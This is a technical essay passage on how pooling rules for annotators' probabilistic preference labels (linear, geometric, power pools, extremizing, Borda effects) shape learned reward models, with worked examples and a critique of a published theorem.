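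The same adjustment explains the 38% in the table. Ana gave 10% to "A or B" and Ben gave 90%, so dropping C after pooling gives Ana a weight of 0.1 and Ben 0.9. But removing C for copyright reasons did not show that Ben was right. Elkin and Pettigrew's objection works for forecasts, where evidence can justify giving more weight to the better predictor, but it is much weaker when the probabilities express how much people like each answer.

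### Why no rule has all four

The next table shows which rules satisfy the four axioms when there are at least three answers and more than one annotator has some weight. A dictatorship is a rule that always copies the same annotator.

| Rule | Unanimity | Zero | Eventwise independence | External Bayesianity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Geometric | yes | where defined | no | yes |
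| Other power pools | yes | where defined | no | no |
| Median, rescaled | yes | where defined | no | no |
| Majority vote | no | yes | no | no |
| Dictatorship | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the dictatorship can satisfy all four. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence.

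To sketch the proof, suppose for simplicity that one function D turns the individual probabilities of any event into a pooled one. If A and B can't both happen, and people give A the probabilities x and B the probabilities y, they give "A or B" the probabilities x + y. The pooled probabilities must add up too, so D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only functions that satisfy this equation and never go negative are weighted sums, and unanimity requires the weights to sum to 1.

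Madansky showed in 1964 that a linear pool satisfies external Bayesianity only if one person has all the weight. Genest strengthened this result in 1984 by showing that any rule satisfying two appealing axioms depends on only one person's opinion. In the version that Koliander and colleagues prove, the axioms are eventwise independence and external Bayesianity.

The conflict disappears when annotators compare only two answers. "A or B" then covers every possibility, so the only requirement on D is that D(x) + D(1 − x) = 1. The geometric pool meets this requirement, so it satisfies all four axioms as long as nobody says 0% or 100%. The median does too if the number of annotators is odd, because shared evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount and the same person stays in the middle. The linear pool still violates external Bayesianity. The impossibility result therefore matters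 only when annotators divide 100% among three or more answers. Park and colleagues define their feedback that way, although their proposed training algorithm uses two answers at a time.

Counting the axioms each rule satisfies is a poor way to choose a rule. Koliander and colleagues check twelve axioms and find that dictatorship satisfies ten, more than any other rule on their list. They also report that geometric pooling is the only kind of rule that satisfies external Bayesianity and computes each option's pooled value, before rescaling, from the probabilities of that option alone. Dietrich and List, however, consider the extra conditions in such results technical and write that geometric pooling still lacks a fully compelling justification from axioms.

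The axioms show one advantage of asking for probabilities. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows, roughly, that any rule for combining rankings that satisfies a few mild conditions makes one person a dictator. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, also by Dietrich and List, shows that the same kinds of axioms (independence and preserving consensus) lead to dictatorship for rankings and yes-or-no judgments but to linear averaging for probabilities. For this reason, Park and colleagues cite opinion pooling as one way around Arrow's theorem.

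### The pool as the closest point

Another way to choose a rule is to find the probabilities closest to everyone's opinions. The result depends on how we measure distance. Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, so minimising KL(opinion‖pool) gives a different pool from minimising KL(pool‖opinion).

Call the candidate pool Q. The weighted sum of the divergences from the opinions to Q is

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖Q) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₐ Pᵢ(a) log Pᵢ(a) − Σₐ [Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(a)] log Q(a)

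The first term on the right does not involve Q. The expression in square brackets is the linear pool, so the second term is the cross-entropy between the linear pool and Q. This is smallest when Q equals the linear pool, which is therefore the closest point in this sense. The cross-entropy loss used to train reward models has the same form, so a developer who trains on each annotator's soft label separately, with equal weights, is already fitting the model to the linear pool.

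In the other direction, the sum is

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(Q‖Pᵢ) = Σₐ Q(a) [log Q(a) − Σᵢ wᵢ log Pᵢ(a)] = KL(Q‖G) − log c

where G is the geometric pool and c is the total of the weighted geometric means before rescaling. Since c does not depend on Q, and KL(Q‖G) is zero only when Q equals G, the geometric pool is the closest point. The remainder, −log c, measures how much the annotators disagree. It is zero when they all agree, 0.23 for the opinions 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and 0.57 for 0.01, 0.7 and 0.8.

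For that second set of opinions, the two candidate pools compare as follows.

| Candidate pool | Average KL(opinion‖pool) | Average KL(pool‖opinion) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.503 | 0.304 | 0.644 |
| Geometric, 0.313 | 0.382 | 0.566 |

Most of the difference comes from the annotator who gave A 1%. KL(pool‖opinion) is very large when the pool puts substantial probability on something a person considers nearly impossible. With a pool of 0.503, KL(pool‖opinion) is 1.63 for this annotator, while KL(opinion‖pool) is only 0.64. The geometric pool suits a developer who wants to avoid labels that anyone would find absurd, while the linear pool suits one who doesn't want to underweight anything that someone considers likely.

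Koliander and colleagues prove that the whole power family has a similar derivation. For α other than 0 and 1, they use the α-divergence

D_α(P‖Q) = [Σₐ P(a)^α Q(a)^(1−α) − 1] / (α(α − 1))

The probabilities in Q must sum to 1, so the weighted sum of these divergences is smallest when its derivative with respect to Q(a) is the same for every answer a. This makes Q(a)^α proportional to Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(a)^α, which is the power pool with the same α. The two KL divergences are the limits as α approaches 1 and 0. The choice of α therefore determines which disagreements with the annotators count as most serious.

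Minimising other distances gives familiar rules. The linear pool also minimises the sum of squared differences from the opinions, and when a question has two possible answers, the median minimises the sum of absolute differences. These derivations clarify the choice between rules, but they don't show which distance a developer should use.

### Weights for annotators

In the examples so far, every annotator has had the same weight. If the annotator who said 90% is a specialist and gets half the weight, and the other two get a quarter each, the linear pool rises from 0.57 to 0.65 and the geometric pool from 0.60 to 0.70.

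Dietrich and List distinguish two aims that lead to different weights. More competent people should count for more if the pool is meant to be as accurate as possible, but everyone should arguably count equally if it is meant to represent a group fairly, even if some members know more. Equal weights are the only fixed weights that make the linear and geometric pools treat annotators interchangeably. Koliander and colleagues note that weights can instead vary with the opinions given without breaking this symmetry, as long as the same formula computes them for everyone.

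People are rarely equally good at every subject, so a developer can give a doctor more weight on medical prompts and a programmer more weight on code. This is safe because each prompt has its own linear pool. Within a pool, an annotator's weight must be the same for every answer. If it were 0.8 for answer A and 0.3 for answer B, the pooled probabilities might not add up to 1.

Estimating competence is harder. When forecasters make many predictions and later learn the outcomes, an algorithm can adjust each forecaster's weight after each outcome. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* shows that simple gradient-based updates learn good weights for a broad class of pooling methods, because the pooled forecast's score is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. Preference labels usually have no outcome to check against, so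 a developer would need a substitute, such as a poll of users on a sample of the labeled pairs.

Good weights also depend on how much people's information overlaps. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* derives the best weights for people who start from the same beliefs and see different but related data. For example, if two of three annotators always rely on the same search engine, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who checked separate sources. Giving all three equal weight would count the search engine twice.

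### Why averages are underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any non-trivial weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, however well the weights are chosen. The average also lacks sharpness, which means that it stays too close to the middle.

Suppose exactly one of two answers, A or B, is correct, and both are equally likely. Two annotators consult independent sources, each of which is right 80% of the time. Each annotator gives 80% to the answer her source supports, so both are perfectly calibrated. When both sources support A, the average probability for A is 80%. But both sources are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 64/68 ≈ 94% of the time. The average is too low because it doesn't count the second source as additional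 evidence.

The general reason is a short calculation. Let Y be 1 if A is correct and 0 otherwise, let p₁ and p₂ be two calibrated forecasts, and let m be their average. Calibration implies that the covariance of Y with each forecast equals that forecast's variance. If m were calibrated, the covariance of Y with m would equal the variance of m. Instead,

Cov(Y, m) − Var(m) = Var(p₁ − p₂)/4

The right side is positive whenever the forecasts differ, so outcomes change more than one-for-one with m. In the two-source example they change 1.47 times as much as m, so an average of 80%, 30 points above one half, should have been 94%, 44 points above.

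To correct this, forecasters *extremize* the pool by pushing it away from 50%. A simple method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor a greater than 1:

log-odds of the pool = a × (average of the individual log-odds)

With a = 1, this is the equally weighted geometric pool. With a = 2, the two annotators who both say 80% get a pooled probability of 94%, which is the right figure. Without this adjustment, the geometric pool stays at 80%, so averaging log-odds instead of probabilities does not solve the problem. Ranjan and Gneiting extremize differently, by passing the linear pool through a curve from the beta family, with a shape fitted to past outcomes. One such curve, 3x² − 2x³, turns 0.80 into 0.90 and the first example's 0.57 into 0.60.

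The right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence people share. Dietrich and List describe the two extremes. If everyone has the same information, their agreement adds nothing and the geometric pool is suitable. If everyone has entirely separate information, the right rule is multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities without taking a root. For two answers that were equally likely beforehand, this is the same as setting a to the number of annotators, so the opinions 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 would pool to 0.77 instead of 0.60. Multiplicative pooling violates unanimity preservation by design, because if several experts start from a much lower figure and each reach 90% from separate evidence, the group should be more than 90% sure.

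Pushing towards the extremes can also be a mistake if the options were not equally likely to begin with. Suppose three annotators know that A comes from a much stronger model and would give it 95% before reading either answer. They then read the answers, notice different faults in A, and each lower their estimate to 90%. All three found evidence against A, so the combined estimate should be lower than 90%, and the calculation gives 67%. Extremizing from 50% would instead raise the estimate above 90%. Developers can avoid this problem by hiding which model wrote each answer and randomising the order, which makes 50% a reasonable starting point.

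Because real annotators' evidence overlaps to an unknown degree, the factor a has to come from data. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post that reviews such methods, describes a study that estimated the best value to be between 1.161 and 3.921. In that study, extremized log-odds had lower squared error than the mean, the median, the ordinary geometric pool and the beta-adjusted linear pool, even though the method's statistical assumptions did not fit the data. The range for a is wide enough to move the label for the three annotators in the first example from 0.62 to 0.83.

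For preference labels, a poll of users could again replace the missing outcomes. The best value of a might be below 1, because overconfident probabilities need the opposite correction. All of this assumes that annotators disagree because they have different evidence about the same question, but they may simply want different things from an answer.

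## What does the pooling rule do to the learned preference model?

Developers normally train a reward model on everyone's labels together, with no record of who gave which label. This has the same effect as averaging the annotators' probabilities, so developers apply a pooling rule even if they never chose one. Averaging weakens strong preferences and can produce probabilities that no set of rewards would generate.

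### The pool that ordinary training applies

The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so only the average label on a pair affects training. Fitting a reward model to everyone's separate soft labels is therefore the same as fitting it to their linear pool.

Enough hard labels give the same result as averaging the annotators' probabilities, because the share of votes for A approaches that average. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models data collection this way, with an annotator drawn at random for each comparison. An annotator's weight in this pool is proportional to the number of pairs she labels, so someone who labels 1,000 pairs counts ten times as much as someone who labels 100 similar ones, whether or not her judgment is better.

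The loss function affects which pool the model learns. With soft labels, a developer could convert each label to log-odds and minimise the squared difference between those log-odds and the model's reward gap. Squared error is smallest at the mean, so the model would fit the average of the annotators' log-odds, which gives the geometric pool. This doesn't work with plain votes, because a label of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds.

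### Strong preferences count for less

Two annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model might have reward gaps of +4, a strong preference for A, and −1, a mild preference for B. The geometric pool averages the gaps and gives 1.5. The linear pool averages the annotators' probabilities of choosing A, 98% and 27%, and gives 63%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.51. The next table keeps the second annotator at −1 and varies the first.

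| Gap of the annotator who prefers A | Pooled gap, geometric | Pooled gap, linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.55 |

The linear pool never goes above 0.55, however much the first annotator likes A, because her probability can't exceed 100%. Linear pooling also produces a smaller gap than geometric pooling when people agree about which answer is better. For example, gaps of 4 and 1 pool to 1.79 linearly and to 2.5 geometrically.

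The difference grows when the developer trains the language model against the reward. At a penalty strength τ of 0.5, a gap of 1.5 multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 20, while a gap of 0.51 multiplies them by 2.8.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a case where this could hurt people. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and most of its customers come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the students who need it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of customers are high-income and have a gap of −1 for an answer that mentions the grant, while 20% are low-income and have a gap of +6. The average gap is +0.4, which favours mentioning it. The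 linear pool gives about 41%, so the reward model learns to leave it out. The pool would stay below 42% however strong the low-income students' preference was.

Averaging the gaps isn't necessarily better. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Averaging also treats everyone's log-odds as if they were on the same scale, so an annotator who writes 99% out of decisiveness or habit gets more influence than one who cares just as much but writes 80%.

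Developers who collect only votes can't make this choice. A pooled 63% could come from the annotators with gaps of +4 and −1, or from two people who both have a gap of 0.51. The average gap is 1.5 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, but anonymous votes look the same in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to get the missing information. One is to ask each annotator for two comparisons instead of one, which is enough under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. Soft labels are more direct, since the first pair of annotators would report 98% and 27%, while the second pair would both report 63%. This is probably the best theoretical reason to ask for probabilities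 when people disagree, though it depends on people reporting numbers that reflect their reward gaps.

### Pooled probabilities that fit no reward

If each annotator's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, their geometric pool does too, and its rewards are the averages of theirs. Geometric pooling averages the annotators' reward gaps, so the gap between A and C still equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Averaging the annotators' probabilities instead usually gives preferences that don't fit a Bradley–Terry model.

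For example, suppose one person has a reward gap of 2 between A and B and another gap of 2 between B and C, while a second person is indifferent among all three. The linear pool gives 69% to both A over B and B over C, which is a gap of 0.80 each. If the pool matched a single set of rewards, these gaps would add up to 1.60 for A over C. But the first person puts 98% on A over C and the second puts 50%, which average to 74%, a gap of only 1.05, so no set of rewards for A, B and C can produce all three pooled probabilities.

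Asking each person to divide 100% among all three answers at once avoids the contradiction, because any single set of probabilities like this fits some set of rewards. The first person would give A, B and C 87%, 12% and 2%, the second would give each answer a third, and the linear pool would be 60%, 23% and 17%. The resulting reward gaps are 0.98 for A over B and 0.26 for B over C, so the developer would conclude that B is much closer to C than to A, although neither person thinks so.

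Linear pooling can even produce a preference cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and each gives their first choice a reward of 4, their second 2 and their last 0. Two of them prefer A to B by 2 and the third prefers B to A by 4, so the linear pool gives A over B a probability of (0.88 + 0.88 + 0.02)/3 = 59%. By symmetry, B over C and C over A also get 59%. Majority vote and the median produce the same cycle with more extreme probabilities. The minimum rule reverses the cycle, giving A over B a probability of only 13%. The geometric pool gives 50% for every pair because each answer has the same average reward.

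A reward model can't represent a cycle, because its scores can only rank the answers or tie them. In this example it would give all three the same score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes dropping the scores and training directly on the pairwise probabilities. The target is a *maximal lottery*, a random mixture of answers that people prefer at least half the time to any other answer or mixture. For the cycle above, the lottery picks each answer a third of the time.

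### What a single reward model learns

When no set of rewards matches the pooled probabilities exactly, training finds the rewards that fit best overall. In the example with the indifferent annotator, if a developer compares all three pairs equally often, these rewards are 0.63 apart.

| Pair | Linear pool | Fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 69% | 65% |
| B over C | 69% | 65% |
| A over C | 74% | 78% |

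Every pair is off by about four percentage points, but A's average over its two comparisons is about 72% in both columns. This follows from setting the slope of the loss to zero. For every answer y, with z running over the answers that the developer compares it with, the best fit satisfies

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

where P is the linear pool. The right side is the *Borda count* of y, after the 18th-century French voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. It is the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a random alternative. The left side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count always gets the higher reward.

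Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for preference learning with what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Their result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. The underlying equation is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on scoring tournaments. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to DPO, where the Borda count determines which answers become more likely relative to the starting model.

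Ranking by Borda count often agrees with ranking by average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that it does so when people's disagreements behave like random noise that is equally large for every answer. They then simulated a case where people disagree only about some options. Each option has a number from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its number, but half of people value an option above 0.8 at twice its number and the other half consider it worthless, so every option's average value equals its number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, which is 0.60 for option 0.5 and 0.55 for option 1. The reward model therefore scored an option that everyone values at 0.5 above one that has an average value of 1 but is worthless to half of people.

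Siththaranjan and colleagues found a related problem in real data from Anthropic's public preference dataset, in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about which ordinary answer was more helpful.

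| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt is usually more "helpful" than a refusal, so helpfulness labels can outweigh harmlessness labels when nobody records which standard each label reflects. The experiment shows that merging labels from different standards has a downside, but not how much of it comes from linear pooling, because the researchers didn't train a model on a geometric pool of the same opinions.

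### The choice of comparisons

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C. If the developer compares all pairs equally often, the Borda count is 60% for A and 70% for B, so B gets the higher reward even though most annotators think A is best. If the developer leaves out C, A gets the higher reward.

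Developers usually sample the candidate answers from a language model, so whether A or B ranks higher depends on how often the model writes C. If they sample the two answers in each pair independently, B ranks above A once C makes up more than a fifth of the samples, even if nobody's opinion of A or B changes.

Near-copies make this worse, because a language model can word the same answer in dozens of ways. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* shows that under ordinary reward training, adding a paraphrase of one answer can change the rewards of unrelated ones. Its remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Ten paraphrases of an answer then share roughly the weight of a single answer. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the weights still depend on how the developer chooses to measure closeness.

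Taking a majority vote on each pair before training gives a different ranking, that of the *Copeland rule*, which orders answers by how many rivals they beat. A beats both of its rivals, so it comes first. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent projects reduce their labels to majority votes and treat the discarded proportions as noise. In this example, whether A or B wins depends on those proportions.

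Neither ranking is clearly right. B is everyone's first or second choice, whereas 40% of people rank A last, so a company that wants to avoid annoying its users might prefer B. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable answers, and note the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives worst-case guarantees for distortion, which is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward that people actually get. It assumes that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a person whose rewards for two answers differ by g chooses the better one with probability σ(ηg), where a larger η means that choices respond more sharply to rewards. As η grows, the worst-case distortion of ordinary reward training without a KL penalty grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion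 to η². A maximal lottery keeps it to about η/2, and no rule that gets only one anonymous comparison from each person can do better. This limit would not apply if people honestly reported probabilities, because a developer who knew η could calculate each person's reward gap and average the gaps.

### How a unanimous preference can lose

If everyone prefers D to C, a reward model should score D higher. Borda count guarantees this when annotators have consistent rankings, because anyone who prefers D to C also prefers D to every answer they rank below C. The guarantee assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, but real reward models compute scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others.

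The simplest case is a linear reward model, which scores each answer by adding up its features with learned weights. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that such a model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator. A simpler example than theirs shows the same failure. Answers vary in length and warmth. Of the annotators, 60% like long, warm answers and care twice as much about warmth as about length, while 40% like short, cool ones. The answers in each training pair differ by one unit of length or one unit of warmth, but not both, and annotators cast plain votes. The longer or warmer answer wins 60% of the time, so the model gives each feature a weight of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Answer D is one unit shorter and 0.75 units warmer than answer C.

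| | Weight on length | Weight on warmth | Reward of D minus reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| The 40% | −1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Model trained on votes | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Average of everyone's rewards | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Everyone prefers D, because the majority gains more from its warmth than it loses from its shorter length, and the minority gains more from the shorter length than it loses from the warmth. The model still scores C higher, because the votes didn't show that the majority cares more about warmth.

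The last row shows what honest soft labels and a geometric pool would produce. This pool averages the gaps, and an average of positive gaps is positive, so it can't overturn a unanimous preference. A linear reward model can also fit the pooled labels exactly. Soft labels with the ordinary linear pool also get this pair right, with a gap of 0.23. But if everyone's preferences were ten times stronger, their probabilities would be so close to 0% or 100% that the labels would be almost the same as votes, and the model would prefer C again.

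Ge and colleagues' theorem is stronger than this example because it holds even when annotators compare every pair of answers on the list. It covers cross-entropy and a wide family of other convex losses. These losses also fail a second axiom, *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward model to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's choices on all pairs form one ranking and the model is able to produce it. Training on majority votes fixes that failure, but Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes overturn a unanimous preference.

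Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It considers only rankings that a linear reward could produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the answer that beats the most rivals by majority vote, among those that could come first in such a ranking, then fills each later place the same way. A computer can do this efficiently, but the rule ranks a fixed list of answers and is not a loss that developers could use in existing training. The researchers stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform current methods.

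Modern reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features, but flexibility doesn't guarantee that they preserve a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that, even with linear annotators, the learned reward can overturn one. This holds when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards and suitable limits on its parameters. Each counterexample is built for a model of a particular size, and the construction for polynomials needs 8 carefully placed answers at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that large reward models often make this mistake.

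Their explanation is that when annotators disagree, every reward gap contradicts somebody, so training penalizes large gaps. This limits how far the model can separate answers, and it mostly separates them by the kinds of difference that are common in the data or large. A unanimous preference about a rare, small difference therefore has little influence. This suggests changing the data instead of the model. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the learned reward always agrees with unanimous preferences if comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly, all differences are the same size, and at least two annotators have different preferences. In the example, this would mean including pairs that trade length against warmth. Covering directions evenly isn't enough if the sizes vary, and majority consistency can fail even when they don't.

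It is unclear how often this matters with human annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that the more people judge a pair, the less likely they are to all agree. They think the axiom is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one answer can be better than another on all of them.

### Is pooling opinions the same as aggregating rewards?

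A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can fit a separate reward function for each person and combine the rewards instead of the probabilities. Park and colleagues study this approach too, with a family of rules that again has a parameter α:

combined reward of a = (1/α) · log[ (exp(αR₁(a)) + … + exp(αRₙ(a))) / n ]

Here Rᵢ(a) is annotator i's reward for answer a. At α = 0 the rule is a plain average. When α is very negative, the rule returns the lowest reward any annotator gives the answer, and when α is very large, it returns the highest.

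Their Theorem 4.3 connects this family to the power pools. It states that if annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model and their rewards share a common lower bound, then pooling their probabilities with some α gives the same result as combining their rewards with the same α and converting the result to probabilities. Park and colleagues justify the reward rules with six fairness axioms, and they fine-tuned summarisation models on rewards combined at five values of α. Both the axioms and the experiments concern rewards, so they apply to pooled opinions only if the two families match.

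To check the theorem, let Zᵢ be the sum of exp(Rᵢ) over all the answers. The Plackett–Luce model then gives exp(Rᵢ(a)) = Zᵢ · Pᵢ(a), and substituting this into the reward rule produces

probability of a ∝ (Z₁^α · P₁(a)^α + … + Zₙ^α · Pₙ(a)^α)^(1/α)

This is a power pool that weights each annotator by Zᵢ^α. At α = 0, the Zᵢ multiply every answer by the same amount and cancel when the developer rescales, so the theorem holds and averaging rewards is the same as geometric pooling. For any other α, the two rules agree in general only if every annotator has the same Z.

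A shared lower bound on rewards doesn't ensure that everyone has the same Z. Suppose Mia's exponentiated rewards for A and B are 9 and 1, and Tom's are 1 and 1.5. Both have a lowest reward of 0, but Mia's Z is 10 and Tom's is 2.5. Mia's probability for A is 90% and Tom's is 40%.

| α | A's probability from combined rewards | A's probability from the power pool |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0.50 | 0.80 |
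| −1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| ∞ | 0.86 | 0.60 |

At α = 1, combining rewards gives (9 + 1)/(9 + 1 + 1 + 1.5) = 0.80, while the linear pool gives 0.65. The two columns move in opposite directions as α increases.

The error is in the step of the proof that goes from log Zᵢ being an upper bound on annotator i's rewards to annotators with the same upper bound having the same Z. The theorem assumes a shared lower bound, not an upper one, and neither is enough to make the Zs equal. Log Zᵢ is higher than the annotator's highest reward by an amount that depends on all their other rewards. For example, Z is 9.4 for someone with rewards of 0, 0 and 2 but 15.8 for someone with rewards of 0, 2 and 2, although their lowest and highest rewards are the same.

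Shifting each person's rewards until every Z equals 1 would make the theorem true by definition, since each reward would then be the logarithm of a probability. No comparison could contradict the shift, because choices depend only on differences between rewards. But the shift would depend on which answers are on the list, and for any α other than 0 it can change which answer wins. For example, multiplying both of Tom's exponentiated rewards by 100 leaves his probabilities at 40% and 60%, but at α = 1 it lowers A's combined probability from 0.80 to 0.42. Only the plain average of rewards (α = 0) avoids this problem, and the theorem already holds in that case.

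A separate problem concerns one of the six fairness axioms, the Pigou–Dalton principle, which Park and colleagues describe as a preference for more equitable outcomes. If one answer gives two people rewards of 0 and 2 and another gives them 1 each, the totals are the same, so the principle favours the equal split. At α = 1, however, the combined reward is log((1 + e²)/2) = 1.43 for the unequal answer and 1 for the equal one. At α = 0 the two tie at 1, and at α = −1 the unequal answer drops to 0.57. The combined reward therefore favours equal splits only when α is negative, and it favours unequal ones when α is positive, including the α = 1 that corresponds to the linear pool.

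A developer who wants to protect the worst-off annotator might therefore choose the minimum rule. For rewards, that rule scores each answer by the lower of Mia's and Tom's rewards, which is 0 for both A and B, so it treats them equally. But the minimum rule for probabilities gives A 80%, even though Tom prefers B.

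## Should opinions be pooled when people disagree about values?

The same pooling rule can make sense when each annotator knows only part of the truth but be hard to defend when annotators want different things from an answer.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a small child. Answers A and B state different doses, and only one is right. A pharmacist gives A a 90% chance of being right, while two laypeople each give it 40%. If all three are calibrated and have separate evidence, and both answers seemed equally likely at the start, the developer should multiply their odds. The combined odds for A are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4, or 80%, whereas a majority vote would pick B. If the two laypeople had each given A 60% instead, the result would be 95%, higher than anyone's estimate.

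The pharmacist counts for more because her probability is further from 50%. If annotators only vote, the developer can weight each vote by the log-odds that the annotator is right, which is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone right 60% of the time.

Now suppose the same three people compare two replies to someone whose dog has died. Reply A is brief and practical, and reply B is long and consoling. One person gives A 90%, and the others give it 40%. Multiplying the odds still produces 80%, but the result no longer estimates anything. One person's strong preference has outweighed the mild preferences of the other two. That might be fair if she would mind not getting her choice much more than they would, but not because she knows more.

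Extremizing is even harder to defend here. If 100 people each favour A at 60%, multiplying their odds gives a reward gap of about 41, although each person's gap is 0.41. That near-certainty would be correct if they were making independent judgments about a dose, but if they were expressing mild preferences about tone, it would train the model as if everyone felt strongly.

When people differ in taste, the developer has to decide whose preferences count and how much. If 80% of annotators are under 30 but only 40% of users are, then to represent the users, the developer would have to give each younger annotator half the usual weight and each older one three times the usual weight, regardless of how careful each annotator is.

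Labels alone often don't reveal why people disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity, interpretation and differing values as sources of disagreement besides error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset of hateful and offensive posts with three annotators per post, and notes that a 2–1 split could mean that one person misread the post. A developer could test why annotators disagree by giving them more information. For example, most disagreements about paracetamol should end once annotators see a dosage table, but they can't look up which reply is kinder.

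### What are annotators for?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule them. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked largely this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

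When annotations are treated as *evidence*, annotators supply information about something other than the designers' opinions, such as a fact like the right dose, or what a community finds offensive. When annotators are treated as having *authority*, their choices count because of who they are. They act as a small legislature, and their legitimacy depends on being a random or representative sample of the public.

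Coyne discusses whether to train on a binary result or on a number such as vote share, but does not match the roles to particular pooling rules. The last column below is an inference from Coyne's argument and the rules' properties.

| Role | Coyne's advice on the result | Pooling rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Binary is usually enough | Weight by agreement with the designers, then extremize |
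| Evidence about a fact | Binary is usually enough | Weight by reliability, then extremize |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | Use a share, not a binary result | Linear pool of votes, weighted to match the community |
| Authority | Depends on fairness; majority rule is a starting point | Equal weights, but no particular rule |

Preference data usually lack outcomes that a developer could use to fit the annotators' weights and the amount of extremizing. With extension, the designers can label a sample of pairs themselves, and their labels serve as those outcomes.

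For factual questions, Coyne defends binary results with reasoning from Condorcet's jury theorem. If people judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Eleven people who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time. The remaining 25% chance of error is a reason to train on a pooled probability instead of a binary result. Using the raw vote share as that probability would be misleading, because a 6–5 split does not mean that the majority's answer is 55% likely to be correct.

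Unlike a geometric pool, a linear pool of votes directly estimates a community's preferences. But if annotators forecast how others would vote, they are estimating a fact about the community, so reliability weights make sense again.

Authority rules out giving some people more weight for their expertise, but it doesn't determine which pooling rule to use. A linear pool limits each person's influence, while a geometric pool comes close to giving a veto to anyone who reports a probability near 0%. Majority vote is familiar, and Coyne notes that people may accept losing one vote more readily if they can win others, but a group that is in the minority on every question would lose every vote.

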